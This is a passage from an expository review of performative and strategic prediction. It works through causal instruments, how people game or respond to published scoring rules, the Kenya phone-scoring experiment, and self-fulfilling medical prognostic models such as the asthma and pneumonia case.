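Harris and colleagues avoid this bias by using only the variation in features that changes to the rule produce. To serve as an instrument, a rule must change the features, affect the outcome only through them, and be independent of the hidden background of the person it scores.

With several features, the calculation has three steps, known together as *two-stage least squares*. An invented example for SAT scores and school grades shows how they work:

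1. Regress the features on the weights of the published rules. Suppose an extra unit of weight on SAT scores raises average SAT scores by 2 and average grades by 0.4. An extra unit on grades raises SAT scores by 0.4 and grades by 1.
2. Regress college results on the weights of the published rules. Suppose an extra unit of weight on SAT scores raises results by 0.2, and an extra unit on grades raises them by 0.5.
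3. Find the true weights that explain these changes. If they are a for SAT scores and b for grades, then 2a + 0.4b = 0.2 and 0.4a + b = 0.5. The solution is a = 0 and b = 0.5.

Harris and colleagues point out that the numbers from the second step alone are enough to find the rule that would improve outcomes most. Here, that rule has weights in the ratio 0.2 to 0.5, so it rewards SAT scores even though their true weight is zero. Rewarding them improves outcomes only because some of the extra effort also raises grades.

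A university could apply this method to old records if it had recorded which rule was in force when each person applied. Rules from ordinary retraining can work because a rule fitted to earlier applicants is unrelated to the next applicant's background, as long as the population stays the same. But if wealthier people began to apply and the university changed its rule in response, the rule would be correlated with background and the method would fail. Retraining also tends to change the rule less over time, and a rule that has stopped changing provides no further information.

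Harris and colleagues give another reason to want the true weights. Two applicants may be identical in everything that affects college results, yet an hour of effort may raise one's SAT score by 2 and the other's by 1. With the usual quadratic cost of effort and a weight of 0.5 on SAT scores, the first applicant's overall score rises by 1 point and the second's by 0.25. Scoring by the true weights removes this gap, while other rules can make it arbitrarily large.

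### When only the admitted have outcomes

All these methods assume that the university eventually sees how well each applicant would have done, but it sees college results only for those it admits. *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (Vo, Aadil and colleagues, 2023) shows that this invalidates the instrument, because a change of rule changes who gets in as well as how applicants prepare. If more weight on SAT scores leads to a wealthier class, its results may improve for reasons that have nothing to do with anyone's SAT score.

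Their solution is to compare rounds in which the rule differs only in scale, such as (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1). Doubling the weights makes everyone try harder. If all applicants improve by the same amount and the university admits a fixed share of them by rank, the same kinds of people get in under both rules. Any difference between the two classes then comes from the extra effort. With the responses in the example above, doubling the weights raises average SAT scores by 1.2, grades by 0.7 and college results by 0.35. This gives one equation, 1.2a + 0.7b = 0.35, so the university needs at least one more pair of rules to find both a and b.

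Vo and colleagues find that when several universities compete for the same applicants, none can correct the problem alone. Each university's rule affects how applicants prepare for all of them, and an admitted student may enrol elsewhere. The method works if all the universities rescale their rules in the same rounds, which Vo and colleagues suggest a regulator could arrange. They tested it only on simulated students, and it depends heavily on the assumption that everyone responds equally.

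### Does a causal model need retraining?

Kulynych (2022) argues in *Causal Prediction Can Induce Performative Stability* that a decision-maker may be able to stop retraining once it has found the causes of the outcome. Two versions of the abstract differ on which features the model must use. Kulynych writes in one that a model using only direct causes of the outcome needs no further adaptation, and in the other that a model "might not require" any if it uses the outcome's *Markov blanket*, the smallest set of features that contains all the available information about the outcome. A Markov blanket usually includes effects of the outcome as well as causes.

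The difference matters when people can change those effects. In the chain from practice to skill to test score, the Markov blanket of skill contains both practice and the test score. If applicants learn test tricks, the relationship between scores and skill changes, so a model that uses scores has to change too. A model based on practice alone avoids this problem. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) explain in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* that people's responses can change how much they practise, but not the distribution of skill at each level of practice.

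Such a model is stable however strongly people respond, so it doesn't require the weak feedback that Perdomo and colleagues assumed. However, it must have the right functional form. Suppose the outcome is the square of a feature x, and the decision-maker fits a straight line. When x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of 1. If people respond by raising x so that it is spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best slope becomes 3, although the causal relationship hasn't changed. The argument also fails if a hidden cause affects both practice and skill, or if decisions based on the score affect skill directly.

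Using only causes can throw away useful information. In the practice example, predicting skill from practice alone leaves an error variance of 1, but adding the test score reduces it to 0.5. If the test is supervised well enough that nobody can manipulate the score, there is no reason to leave it out. Kühne and colleagues therefore recommend using the *stable blanket*, which consists of the direct causes of the outcome, the effects of the outcome that people can't manipulate directly or indirectly, and the other direct causes of those effects. They prove that this set predicts at least as accurately as the direct causes alone, whether agents want a high score with little effort or are trying to make the model fail.

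In their simulations, a model that used every feature did well when agents could make only small changes, but its error rose sharply as they gained more freedom. A model that used the stable blanket was always more accurate than one that used only the direct causes. Kühne and colleagues found a similar pattern with real measurements from a tunnel fitted with a light source and sensors, in which a simulated opponent chose how to disturb two of the sensors. The opponent could shift predictions only for the model that used every sensor. The experiment also showed that the graph is easy to get wrong. The tunnel's documentation suggested a graph in which certain readings were independent, but statistical tests rejected this, perhaps because background light affected all the sensors.

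The stable blanket isn't always the best choice. Kühne and colleagues construct a case in which it is empty, so the model has no features to predict from and its average squared error is 0.25. But there is a limit to how often people's manipulation can make one of the excluded features wrong. If that limit is 10% of the time, for example, a model that used the feature would have an error of at most 0.09.

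### People who followed the old rule

Retraining corrected the university's mistake about cars, but applicants who had rented a car would lose their advantage if they reapplied. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in *recourse*, where the institution itself tells rejected applicants what to change to be accepted. If a company advises applicants to increase their activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, many may use tools that generate activity automatically. The company's next model will then give GitHub activity less weight and may reject those who followed the advice.

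Even advice to change a real cause can fail if the original model relied on an effect. In one of König and colleagues' examples, a degree makes people more likely to be qualified, but so does an unrecorded trait, autonomy. Among people without a degree, only the qualified are active on GitHub, so the company rejects applicants who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity. These applicants have low autonomy, and if they all get a degree, only 18% of them will be qualified, compared with 55% of earlier graduates. If a fifth of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice, the share of all graduates who are qualified falls to 43%. A company that requires at least 50% would then reject every graduate, including those who already had a degree before the advice was given.

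König and colleagues prove that this can't happen under certain conditions, for example when causes and noise add up. They also compared types of advice in simulations, including one based on real college admissions data. Applicants advised to take the easiest route to a better score changed an effect of the outcome, and refitting the model on the new data cut their acceptance rate by nearly 80% in the college setting. The acceptance rate stayed the same in every setting tested for applicants advised to become better qualified, who changed a cause instead.

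## Predicting how people will respond to a rule

Retraining and instruments both rely on responses that have already happened. To choose a good rule before publishing it, a decision-maker has to predict how people will respond, and a correct causal graph isn't enough for that.

Suppose a lender rewards applicants for paying off debts. It expects the average applicant to pay off two debts, and expects each one to raise the chance of repaying the new loan by 4 percentage points, so it predicts a gain of 8 points. If both figures are double the true values, applicants pay off one debt on average and the true gain is 2 points, a quarter of the prediction. Errors can also cancel. A lender that expected applicants to pay off only half a debt on average would predict 0.5 × 4 = 2 points, which is correct. If it then corrected its estimate of the response but not its estimate of the effect, it would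 predict 4 points, which is further from the true gain.

### When outcomes change with the features

In *Causal Strategic Classification*, Horowitz and Rosenfeld combine the two predictions. Their decision-maker accepts or rejects each agent, and wants its decisions to match the outcomes that occur after everyone has responded. It has no separate wish to make outcomes better. They divide the variables into three types:

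- *Causal features* are visible and affect the outcome.
- *Correlative features* are visible and don't affect the outcome, but they carry information about hidden causes.
- *Hidden causes* affect the outcome, and agents don't change them when they respond.

Suppose 300 loan applicants have three certificates each, and 80% of them would repay. Another 200 have two certificates each, and 50% of them would repay. A bank starts requiring three certificates, and all 200 get a third. If certificates are correlated with repayment but don't cause it, these 200 still repay at 50%, so the repayment rate among people with three certificates falls to 68%. The bank could calculate this in advance if it had the original records and knew how people respond, but it could not identify which individuals had added a certificate, however much extra data it had.

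If certificates affect repayment and are unrelated to its hidden causes, the newcomers repay at 80%, like everyone else with three certificates. The old relationship still holds, but the bank may lack the records to estimate it. If it required six certificates and nobody had ever had six, it would have to guess how often such people repay.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld's algorithm uses both types of feature:

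1. From records collected before any rule, estimate how common each combination of features is. Also fit a model of the outcome, in which the correlative features stand in for the hidden causes.
2. For each person in those records, calculate the best response to a candidate rule. Predict her new outcome from her new causal features and her *old* correlative ones, because her hidden causes haven't changed. If she wouldn't respond, keep her recorded outcome.
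3. Publish the rule that makes the fewest errors on these predicted outcomes.
4. Collect the features and outcomes of people who have responded. Their original correlative features are no longer visible, so estimate them by averaging over all the starting points from which a person would have moved to the observed position.
5. Add these people to the records, refit the outcome model and repeat.

The algorithm can also explore, using an extra term in step 3 that favours rules leading people towards combinations of features with few records. The term's weight shrinks over time. In one artificial example, no straight line could separate the qualified people from the unqualified, and methods that ignored causes got only 50% of cases right. The algorithm reached 100% by finding a rule that led one unqualified group to become qualified, but it never found such a rule without exploration.

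Horowitz and Rosenfeld also tested the algorithm on public datasets about card fraud and spam. They simulated the responses and used a fitted formula to generate the new outcomes.

| Method | Predicts responses | Predicts new outcomes | Accuracy, card fraud | Accuracy, spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | No | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| Retraining on the latest data | No | No | 75.8% | 77.2% |
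| Standard strategic method | Yes | No | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| Full algorithm with exploration | Yes | Yes | 87.8% | 92.7% |

In the spam test, increasing one causal feature improved the outcome within the range of the original records but worsened it beyond that range. The standard strategic method correctly predicted that people would increase this feature, but it treated outcomes as fixed. It turned good outcomes into bad ones in 7.2% of cases, and its estimated accuracy was 91.2%, compared with an actual accuracy of 84.0%.

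On the card-fraud data, the full algorithm was more accurate but left the people being scored worse off on average than ordinary training did. It improved the outcome in about 12% of cases, compared with less than 1% for the other methods. But average welfare, meaning the value of the decision minus the burden of responding, was −0.65 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.25 under ordinary training.

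Someone has to tell the algorithm which features are causal. When Horowitz and Rosenfeld deliberately mislabelled some of them, accuracy fell slowly, and even with every label wrong, the algorithm was at least as accurate as the standard strategic method. Dropping the same features instead made accuracy fall sharply. Their simulated agents responded according to the formula that the algorithm assumed, so they didn't test errors in that formula in a similar way.

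### If everyone responds perfectly

That formula, the usual one, assumes that every agent knows the rule and makes the best response to it. When the rule is a threshold, an agent then either moves exactly to the threshold or doesn't move, so scores should pile up at the threshold and leave a gap just below it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that real scores often look different. A 2003 dataset of credit scores shows no jump at 620, then a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, though this is only suggestive, since lenders use different cutoffs and other information. Yelp rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star, and restaurants can post fake reviews, but ratings don't bunch just above the rounding points.

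Marks in New York's high school exit exams bunched at the pass mark because teachers were adjusting them. The teachers knew the cutoff and had full control over the marks. The bunching disappeared after the state reformed its grading procedures in 2012, even though students still had strong reasons to want to pass.

Assuming that people respond perfectly also gives misleading results about retraining. Suppose equal numbers of job applicants have each score from 1 to 10. Of those with a score of 1, 5% are qualified, and the share rises by 10 percentage points with each extra point, reaching 55% at a score of 6. An employer that wants to minimize mistakes accepts everyone who scores at least 6. Applicants who respond can raise their score by up to 2 points without becoming more qualified.

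If everyone responds, the applicants with scores of 4 and 5 move up to 6. Only 45% of the people who now have a 6 are qualified, so the employer raises the threshold to 7. Applicants with scores of 5 and 6 then move up to 7, where 55% are qualified, and nobody is left just below the threshold. No other threshold fits these data better, so 7 is stable.

Now suppose that one applicant in a hundred never responds. When the threshold is 7, the only applicants who still score 6 are those who didn't respond, and 55% of them are qualified. The employer therefore lowers the threshold to 6, but then the other applicants respond and it has to raise the threshold to 7 again. The employer alternates between the two thresholds forever. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that with continuous scores, no stable threshold exists if any fraction of the population, however small, doesn't respond while the rest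 respond perfectly.

An employer could instead anticipate the response and set the best threshold from the start. If everyone responds, the best threshold is 8, because exactly the people who started with at least 6 will reach it. If only half respond, the best threshold is 7. An employer that wrongly assumed everyone would respond and set the threshold at 8 would make ten more mistakes per 1,000 applicants, and qualified people would have to do more to be accepted.

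Jagadeesan and colleagues show that this happens quite generally. They compare perfect response with a broad class of alternatives, in which agents never spend more than acceptance is worth and are never worse off when the threshold falls. Under mild assumptions, perfect response leads to the highest "best" threshold in the class, and therefore to the highest *social burden*, the average cost that a qualified person must incur to be accepted.

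Their alternative is *noisy response*, in which each agent responds to the true threshold plus a random error. Some people overshoot and waste effort, while others make an effort and still fall short. These errors smooth out the pile-up, so a small change in the threshold causes only a small change in the data. Even if some people don't respond at all, there is then a *locally* stable threshold, meaning one that the current data give no reason to adjust slightly. The decision-maker can also study individuals to estimate their costs and the size of their errors, then use these estimates to calculate the best threshold before deploying anything.

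Adding noise to people's responses makes the model of behaviour more realistic, but changing a person's features still never changes their outcome in this model. Horowitz and Rosenfeld allow features to causally affect outcomes, but still assume that people respond perfectly.

### Acting without knowing the result

A person who knows the threshold may still not know what her effort will achieve. In the model by Xie and colleagues, a student who studies or hires an impostor is imitating people who are already qualified, without knowing what mark she will get. She knows only the chances of success and detection, and the cost of each action doesn't depend on how much her mark rises.

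Suppose studying makes a student qualified 30% of the time at one college, which catches 20% of impostors. Suppose also that at a second college, studying succeeds 60% of the time and the college catches half of the impostors. The chances of passing given below for both colleges are invented.

| | Easy exam | Medium exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people who pass | 100% | 80% | 10% |
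| People who studied but failed to become qualified, and pass | 100% | 30% | 1% |
| First college: accepted after cheating | 80% | 64% | 8% |
| First college: accepted after studying | 100% | 45% | 3.7% |
| Second college: accepted after cheating | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Second college: accepted after studying | 100% | 60% | 6.4% |

In the first college, cheating has the biggest advantage over studying when the exam is of medium difficulty, so making a medium exam harder would reduce cheating. In the second, studying is always the better choice, but its advantage shrinks from 50 percentage points to about 1 as the exam gets harder. If students differ in how burdensome they find each action, more of them will cheat on harder exams. Xie and colleagues prove that the first pattern occurs whenever the chance that studying succeeds and the chance of detection add up to less than 100%, and the second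 whenever they add up to 100% or more. Raising the threshold, which restored accuracy when families bought unread books, can therefore increase or reduce cheating.

They also split a college's gain from anticipating these choices into three parts: the benefit from students who successfully improve, the loss from students who try and fail but get in anyway, and the loss from undetected cheats. A college can weight these parts differently when it chooses a threshold, for example to discourage cheating more strongly. The model assumes that every unqualified student either studies or cheats, but in reality many would do neither if the exam were hard enough.

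### What people did in Kenya

The best evidence here on how people actually respond comes from the phone experiment that Björkegren and colleagues ran in Kenya. They designed their app to resemble those of digital lenders, which score applicants by how they use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so in the last stage they paid people according to predictions of characteristics such as income and intelligence.

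In the earlier weeks, when the app rewarded one behaviour at a time, people found some behaviours much easier to change than others. The resulting estimates imply that a typical person would send about 29 more texts a week if paid a shilling (about one US cent) per text, but would make only two more calls if paid a shilling per call. People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, and those at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as those at the 10th.

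Differences in how much people respond make a rule less accurate in a way that subtracting a constant from every score can't fully correct. When some people send 50 extra texts and others send no extra texts, the number of texts partly measures how willing someone is to send texts for money. But if the people who respond most are also the ones the decision-maker is looking for, their response is useful information.

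In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it classified the participant as, for example, a high earner. Björkegren and colleagues randomly varied which of two rules applied and whether participants could see it. The *standard* rule was a regression on data from weeks without incentives. The *strategy-robust* rule was chosen to minimise the expected error after people responded to it. For income, the standard rule added 0.63 shillings per call made and 0.07 per text received, and deducted 0.40 per text sent. The robust rule kept most of the reward for calls, cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.11, and replaced texts received with evening texts, which are harder to change.

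Averaged over all the characteristics, the typical error in dollars was as follows:

| | Hidden from participants | Shown to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Strategy-robust rule | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The published robust rule's error was 11% lower than the published standard rule's, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5% and could easily have been chance (p = 0.50). The 11% may also overstate a typical user's gain, because Björkegren and colleagues chose the characteristics partly so that the two rules would differ enough to compare.

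The model of responses was better at ranking the rules than at predicting their errors. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the published standard rule, but the actual error was $4.64. It therefore overestimated the robust rule's advantage, predicting $3.76 when the actual advantage was $0.51.

Participants' behaviour looked more like a noisy response than a perfect one. When they could see the rule, about 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, though few individual estimates were statistically significant. When they couldn't see it, only 39% of the changes were in that direction, so people often guessed wrongly how a high earner uses a phone.

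Björkegren and colleagues also found that people seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards, although their data on penalties were sparse. This casts doubt on the car insurer's untested penalty for motorcycle licences. Rewarding one behaviour could also change another: people rewarded for missed incoming calls sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call them. In the three-variable example from Miller and colleagues, interactions of this kind determined whether a test made applicants better or worse. But Björkegren and colleagues could not measure most of these interactions precisely, even with nearly 8,000 person-weeks of data, so they set them all to zero in their final model.

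The experiment tests predictions of behaviour, not of causal effects. The targets were fixed characteristics, and making more calls for a week doesn't raise anyone's income. The results show that anticipating responses can make a rule more accurate when people game it, but not that a lender could predict which rewards would help people repay.

Few lenders could run such an experiment, so Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 outsiders, 13 of them experts, to guess how much people would respond. The costs implied by their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, in a simulation of predicting income, a rule based on the guesses achieved about 80% of the improvement from using the measured costs. For intelligence, using the guesses made almost no difference.

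### Responses suggested by language models

People who can't see a rule may now ask a language model what to do. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, compared the standard theory with advice from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in five settings, including hiring, loans and law school admissions. In each, 1,000 simulated agents divided their effort among features such as education and income. The theoretical agents responded to an approximation of the rule, while the others followed advice from a language model that couldn't see the rule.

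On average, the advice raised scores and qualifications by about as much as the theoretical response did, and GPT-5's advice did better in two of the settings. The models spread effort more evenly across features and varied their advice more from person to person. The theory may therefore predict averages reasonably well even if it is wrong about individuals.

If people follow such advice, keeping a rule secret may protect it less than it did in Kenya. But the simulated agents followed the models' advice exactly, and the researchers decided in advance which features were causal and how hard each was to change. A real applicant might ignore the advice, lack the money to follow it or give up halfway. Xie, Rauch and Zhang leave the comparison with human responses to future work.

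### Choosing a rule when the response is uncertain

A decision-maker that doesn't know how people will respond can play safe by putting less weight on features that people might change. Suppose the outcome equals a single feature with a variance of 1. Half of the people may respond by raising the feature by twice its weight in the rule, but the decision-maker doesn't know whether they will. It can subtract a constant to keep scores right on average. A weight of 1 is perfect if nobody responds, while 0.59 gives the lowest error if half respond by gaming. The expected squared errors are:

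| | Weight of 1 | Weight of 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 0 | 0.17 |
| Half respond by gaming | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Half respond by improving | 0 | 0.23 |

The smaller weight guarantees an error of at most 0.29 in these three cases. But if the feature is causal, the cautious rule is less accurate than the simple one and produces less improvement, because people raise the feature by 1.18 instead of 2. A rule designed to withstand gaming can therefore lead people to improve less. Even with better estimates of how much people respond, the decision-maker would still not know whether they are gaming the rule or improving.

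Retraining can correct some mistakes about how people will respond. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show how standard methods can fail, ordinary regression had an average squared error of 3,961 once people responded. One round of retraining reduced this to 626. They also built a robust rule using cost estimates that were twice the true ones and ignored all interactions. Its error was 10.8, and two rounds of retraining reduced this to 2.5, close to the 1.9 that was possible with the correct costs. But more retraining isn't always better. In simulations based on the phone data, ordinary retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For predicting intelligence, it ended up less accurate than no retraining at all.

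Changing a rule gradually limits the harm that each step can do, if people respond smoothly. Like the car insurer's trials, it also reveals the total effect of a reward. If a bank slightly raises the reward for a feature and repayment improves, it can raise the reward again. But the improvement may not continue, as with the feature in the spam test that helped only within the original range. The bank would detect such a turning point only if it waited for the outcomes of each step before taking the next.

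Gradual change also can't reveal a response that people haven't worked out yet. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a scammer who spent several months studying how a digital lender approved loans, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He then took $30,000 from the firm in one day.

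## When a prediction decides the treatment

When doctors use a model's score to choose a cancer patient's treatment, the score can change the model's own data, because the treatment affects the outcome. This can happen even though patients can't slow a tumour's growth to get a better score. On this decision route, the decision-maker doesn't have to predict how people will respond to a rule, but does have to know what the treatment does for each kind of patient. A model can predict survival accurately without containing that information.

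### Withholding treatment from the patients it helps

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical medical centre as its main example. The centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The therapy has side effects, and experts advise the centre to treat fewer people. It decides to treat only those likely to live longest, assuming that the side effects are justifiable for them. Researchers use the centre's records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from a tumour's growth rate before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones.

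Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. Radiotherapy doesn't affect survival for patients with slow tumours, but raises it from 20% to 40% for those with fast ones.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, slow tumours | Survival, fast tumours | Survival, all patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (the old policy) | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
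| Only slow tumours (the model's policy) | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |
| Only fast tumours | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |

The model's policy leads to 100 additional deaths per 1,000 patients within six months. The opposite policy would have spared as many people the side effects without any additional deaths.

The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. When a model gives only two different scores, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors with the better score and the share of deaths with the worse one. Under the old policy, 60% of survivors had slow tumours and 60% of those who died had fast ones. Under the model's policy, these shares are 75% and 67%. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because the centre's change of policy has made the two groups differ more.

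Retraining doesn't help. Suppose the centre treats anyone with a predicted survival above 50%. The first model predicted 40% for patients with fast tumours, and a model fitted to the new records predicts 20%, so the case for withholding treatment looks stronger. Further refits change nothing, so this model is performatively stable. It is also performatively optimal, because a model that got these patients treated would have to predict that more than 50% of them will survive when only 40% would, and its average squared error would be at least 0.245 instead of 0.20.

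With a threshold of 30%, two models would be stable. One predicts 40% survival for fast tumours, so the patients get treated and 40% survive. The other predicts 20%, so they go untreated and 20% survive. A centre whose first model mistakenly predicted 25% would end up with the model that predicts 20% and never discover the mistake.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose doctors don't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%, and a model predicts 9% for people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. These patients don't get ECMO and die, so the retrained model predicts 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's records won't show it, because nobody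 in the group receives it.

Doctors use some scores this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis a treatment expected to be futile. Using the score helps these patients if the treatment really is futile for them. But their poor prognosis doesn't show that it is, because a patient can have a poor prognosis and still benefit substantially from treatment.

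### When a harmful model keeps its accuracy

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. They call it *harmful* if some group has worse outcomes than before. Their results hold in a simple setting:

- The model uses one feature with two values, such as slow and fast growth, and the share of patients with each value doesn't change.
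- Before the model, doctors treated either everyone or no one.
- Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold.
- The outcome isn't certain in either group.

If the treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely in either group, the model is self-fulfilling. If it makes the outcome less likely in both, the AUC falls. This is because the policy changes for only one group. Suppose the predicted outcome is survival and the treatment works. If everyone was treated before, the group with the poor prognosis loses the treatment and does worse. If no one was treated before, the group with the good prognosis gains the treatment and does better. Both changes widen the gap between the groups and raise the AUC, although the first hurts people and the second helps them.

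A model is harmful in this setting if using it takes away a treatment that was helping a group or introduces one that hurts a group. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was on the old records, so excellent performance in a validation study does not guarantee that using the model will help.

Conversely, a helpful model can look worse once it is in use. Suppose two hospitals have the same mix of patients. Without a certain drug, half the patients would have a 10% risk of a heart attack and the other half a 30% risk. The drug halves both risks. Hospital A has never used the drug, while hospital B has given it to everyone. Each adopts a model and starts treating only the high-risk half.

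| | Hospital A (treated no one before) | Hospital B (treated everyone before) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks before | 20% | 10% |
| Heart attacks after | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| AUC before | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| AUC after | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The AUC falls at both hospitals, and their new records look the same. But per 1,000 patients, the model has prevented 75 heart attacks at A and caused 25 at B. If A withdrew its model because of the lower AUC, it would bring those 75 heart attacks back. (B has at least spared half its patients the drug's cost and side effects, which this definition of harm leaves out.)

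Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in each situation:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

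They recommend this table only for judging past deployments that lacked a proper evaluation. Even then, a hospital that has outcomes from before and after deployment can compare them directly, which also shows the size of the effect. Either comparison can mislead if something else changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or another treatment.

To see whether harmful self-fulfilling models require unusual conditions, van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated what would happen under many combinations of assumptions. In the appendix to their 2023 preprint, they varied the size of the groups, the previous policy, how strongly the feature predicted the outcome, and how the treatment affected each group. This gave 4,840 combinations, from which they dropped those where the feature didn't predict the outcome. The treatment effects were moderate, with odds ratios between 0.4 and 2.5. Harmful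 models with a rising AUC appeared even when the treatment was beneficial on average and its effect didn't differ much between the groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Ordinary treatment effects are therefore enough to cause the problem, but the calculation can't show how often it occurs in hospitals, because the researchers chose the combinations themselves.

### What calibration can reveal

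A calibration check would have exposed the change at the cancer centre, where the original model predicted that 40% of patients with fast tumours would survive and only 20% did. But hospital A's model would also look miscalibrated, because it predicted a 30% risk for patients whose risk turned out to be 15%. Here, calibration shows that outcomes have changed, but not whether the change is good.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, either the treatment hasn't changed or the treatment doesn't affect the outcome. The model makes the same predictions as before, so they can match the new outcomes only if those outcomes haven't changed either. The lender that charged flagged borrowers a higher rate passed its audit because the auditor looked only at records from after deployment. If the lender had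 previously charged everyone the low rate, the older records would have shown these borrowers defaulting at 10%, not the predicted 20%.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude from this theorem that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. That conclusion is too strong if anything besides the predicted outcome matters. If a model led the centre to stop treating slow tumours but keep treating the rest, survival wouldn't change, so the model would stay perfectly calibrated. It would also spare half the patients the side effects of a treatment that doesn't help them.

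The proof also relies on each group having its own score. In a model with many features, patients with the same score may differ in how they respond to treatment. If withholding treatment raised survival by 10 percentage points for half of them and lowered it by 10 percentage points for the other half, the model would stay calibrated while harming some patients and helping others.

### Asthma and pneumonia

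In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, using data on 14,199 patients from 78 US hospitals. They hoped to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which would be cheaper and usually more comfortable. Among the 30% of patients each model rated lowest-risk, fewer than 1.5% died.

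But every patient in the data had been in hospital, so the 1.5% figure describes low-risk patients who received hospital care. The doctors wanted to know how such patients would do without it. Cooper and colleagues wrote that the predictions would need careful validation, preferably in randomised trials.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe a method from the wider project that produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually admitted patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have taken away the intensive care that lowered these patients' risk.

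The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The logistic regression had learned that asthma was protective, but the team could change the weight it gave to asthma. The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern and decided not to use them on patients, mainly because nobody could check what other patterns of this kind the networks contained.

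Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer type of readable model on the same 14,199 patients. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that patients with these other conditions had also received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can delete such a term or redraw it by hand, but can't tell from the data what the correct value would be. Related features, such as wheezing, might also reflect part of the same pattern.

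The explanation is plausible but untested. According to a 2017 talk abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors on the project thought that people with asthma probably also notice breathing problems sooner and seek care earlier. If so, some of their advantage would remain even if the hospital sent them home. The records can't separate the effect of seeking care earlier from the effect of hospital treatment.

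This mistake would have been easier to notice than the one at the cancer centre. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die in hospital and 20% would die at home, and the hospital admits anyone with a predicted risk above 10%. The first model predicts 5%, so these patients go home and 20% of them die, which contradicts the prediction. A hospital that always retrained on its latest records would alternate between admitting them and sending them home, like the school that kept starting and stopping its help for potential dropouts.

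### Updating a model that has prevented bad outcomes

Medical models need updates because populations and treatments change, but a successful model distorts the records used to fit the next one. *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) points out that the more a model and the treatments it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. The paper warns that refitting may not be the best response.

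*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A model predicts that people who take a certain drug are more likely to need emergency hospital care. Doctors see the high scores and take patients off the drug, so fewer have emergencies. The next model is trained on features recorded before doctors stopped the drug and outcomes recorded afterward. These records show patients who were taking the drug and mostly stayed well, so the new model underestimates the drug's danger. If doctors trust the new model, they may leave patients on the drug.

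In causal terms, the first model estimates the risk given the patient's features, E[Y | X]. The second estimates the risk given those features *and* the use of the first model, E[Y | X, do(first score)]. But the hospital then replaces the first model with the second, so the second describes a situation that no longer exists.

Liley and colleagues study what happens when a hospital keeps doing this. In an invented example, a type of patient has a 40% risk, and doctors do more for patients with higher scores, which lowers the risk to 0.4 × (1 − score).

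1. The first score is 40%, and the doctors' efforts reduce the risk to 24%.
2. The second model gives a score of 24%. Doctors do less, and the risk rises to 30.4%.
3. The third model gives 30.4%, and the risk falls to 27.8%.

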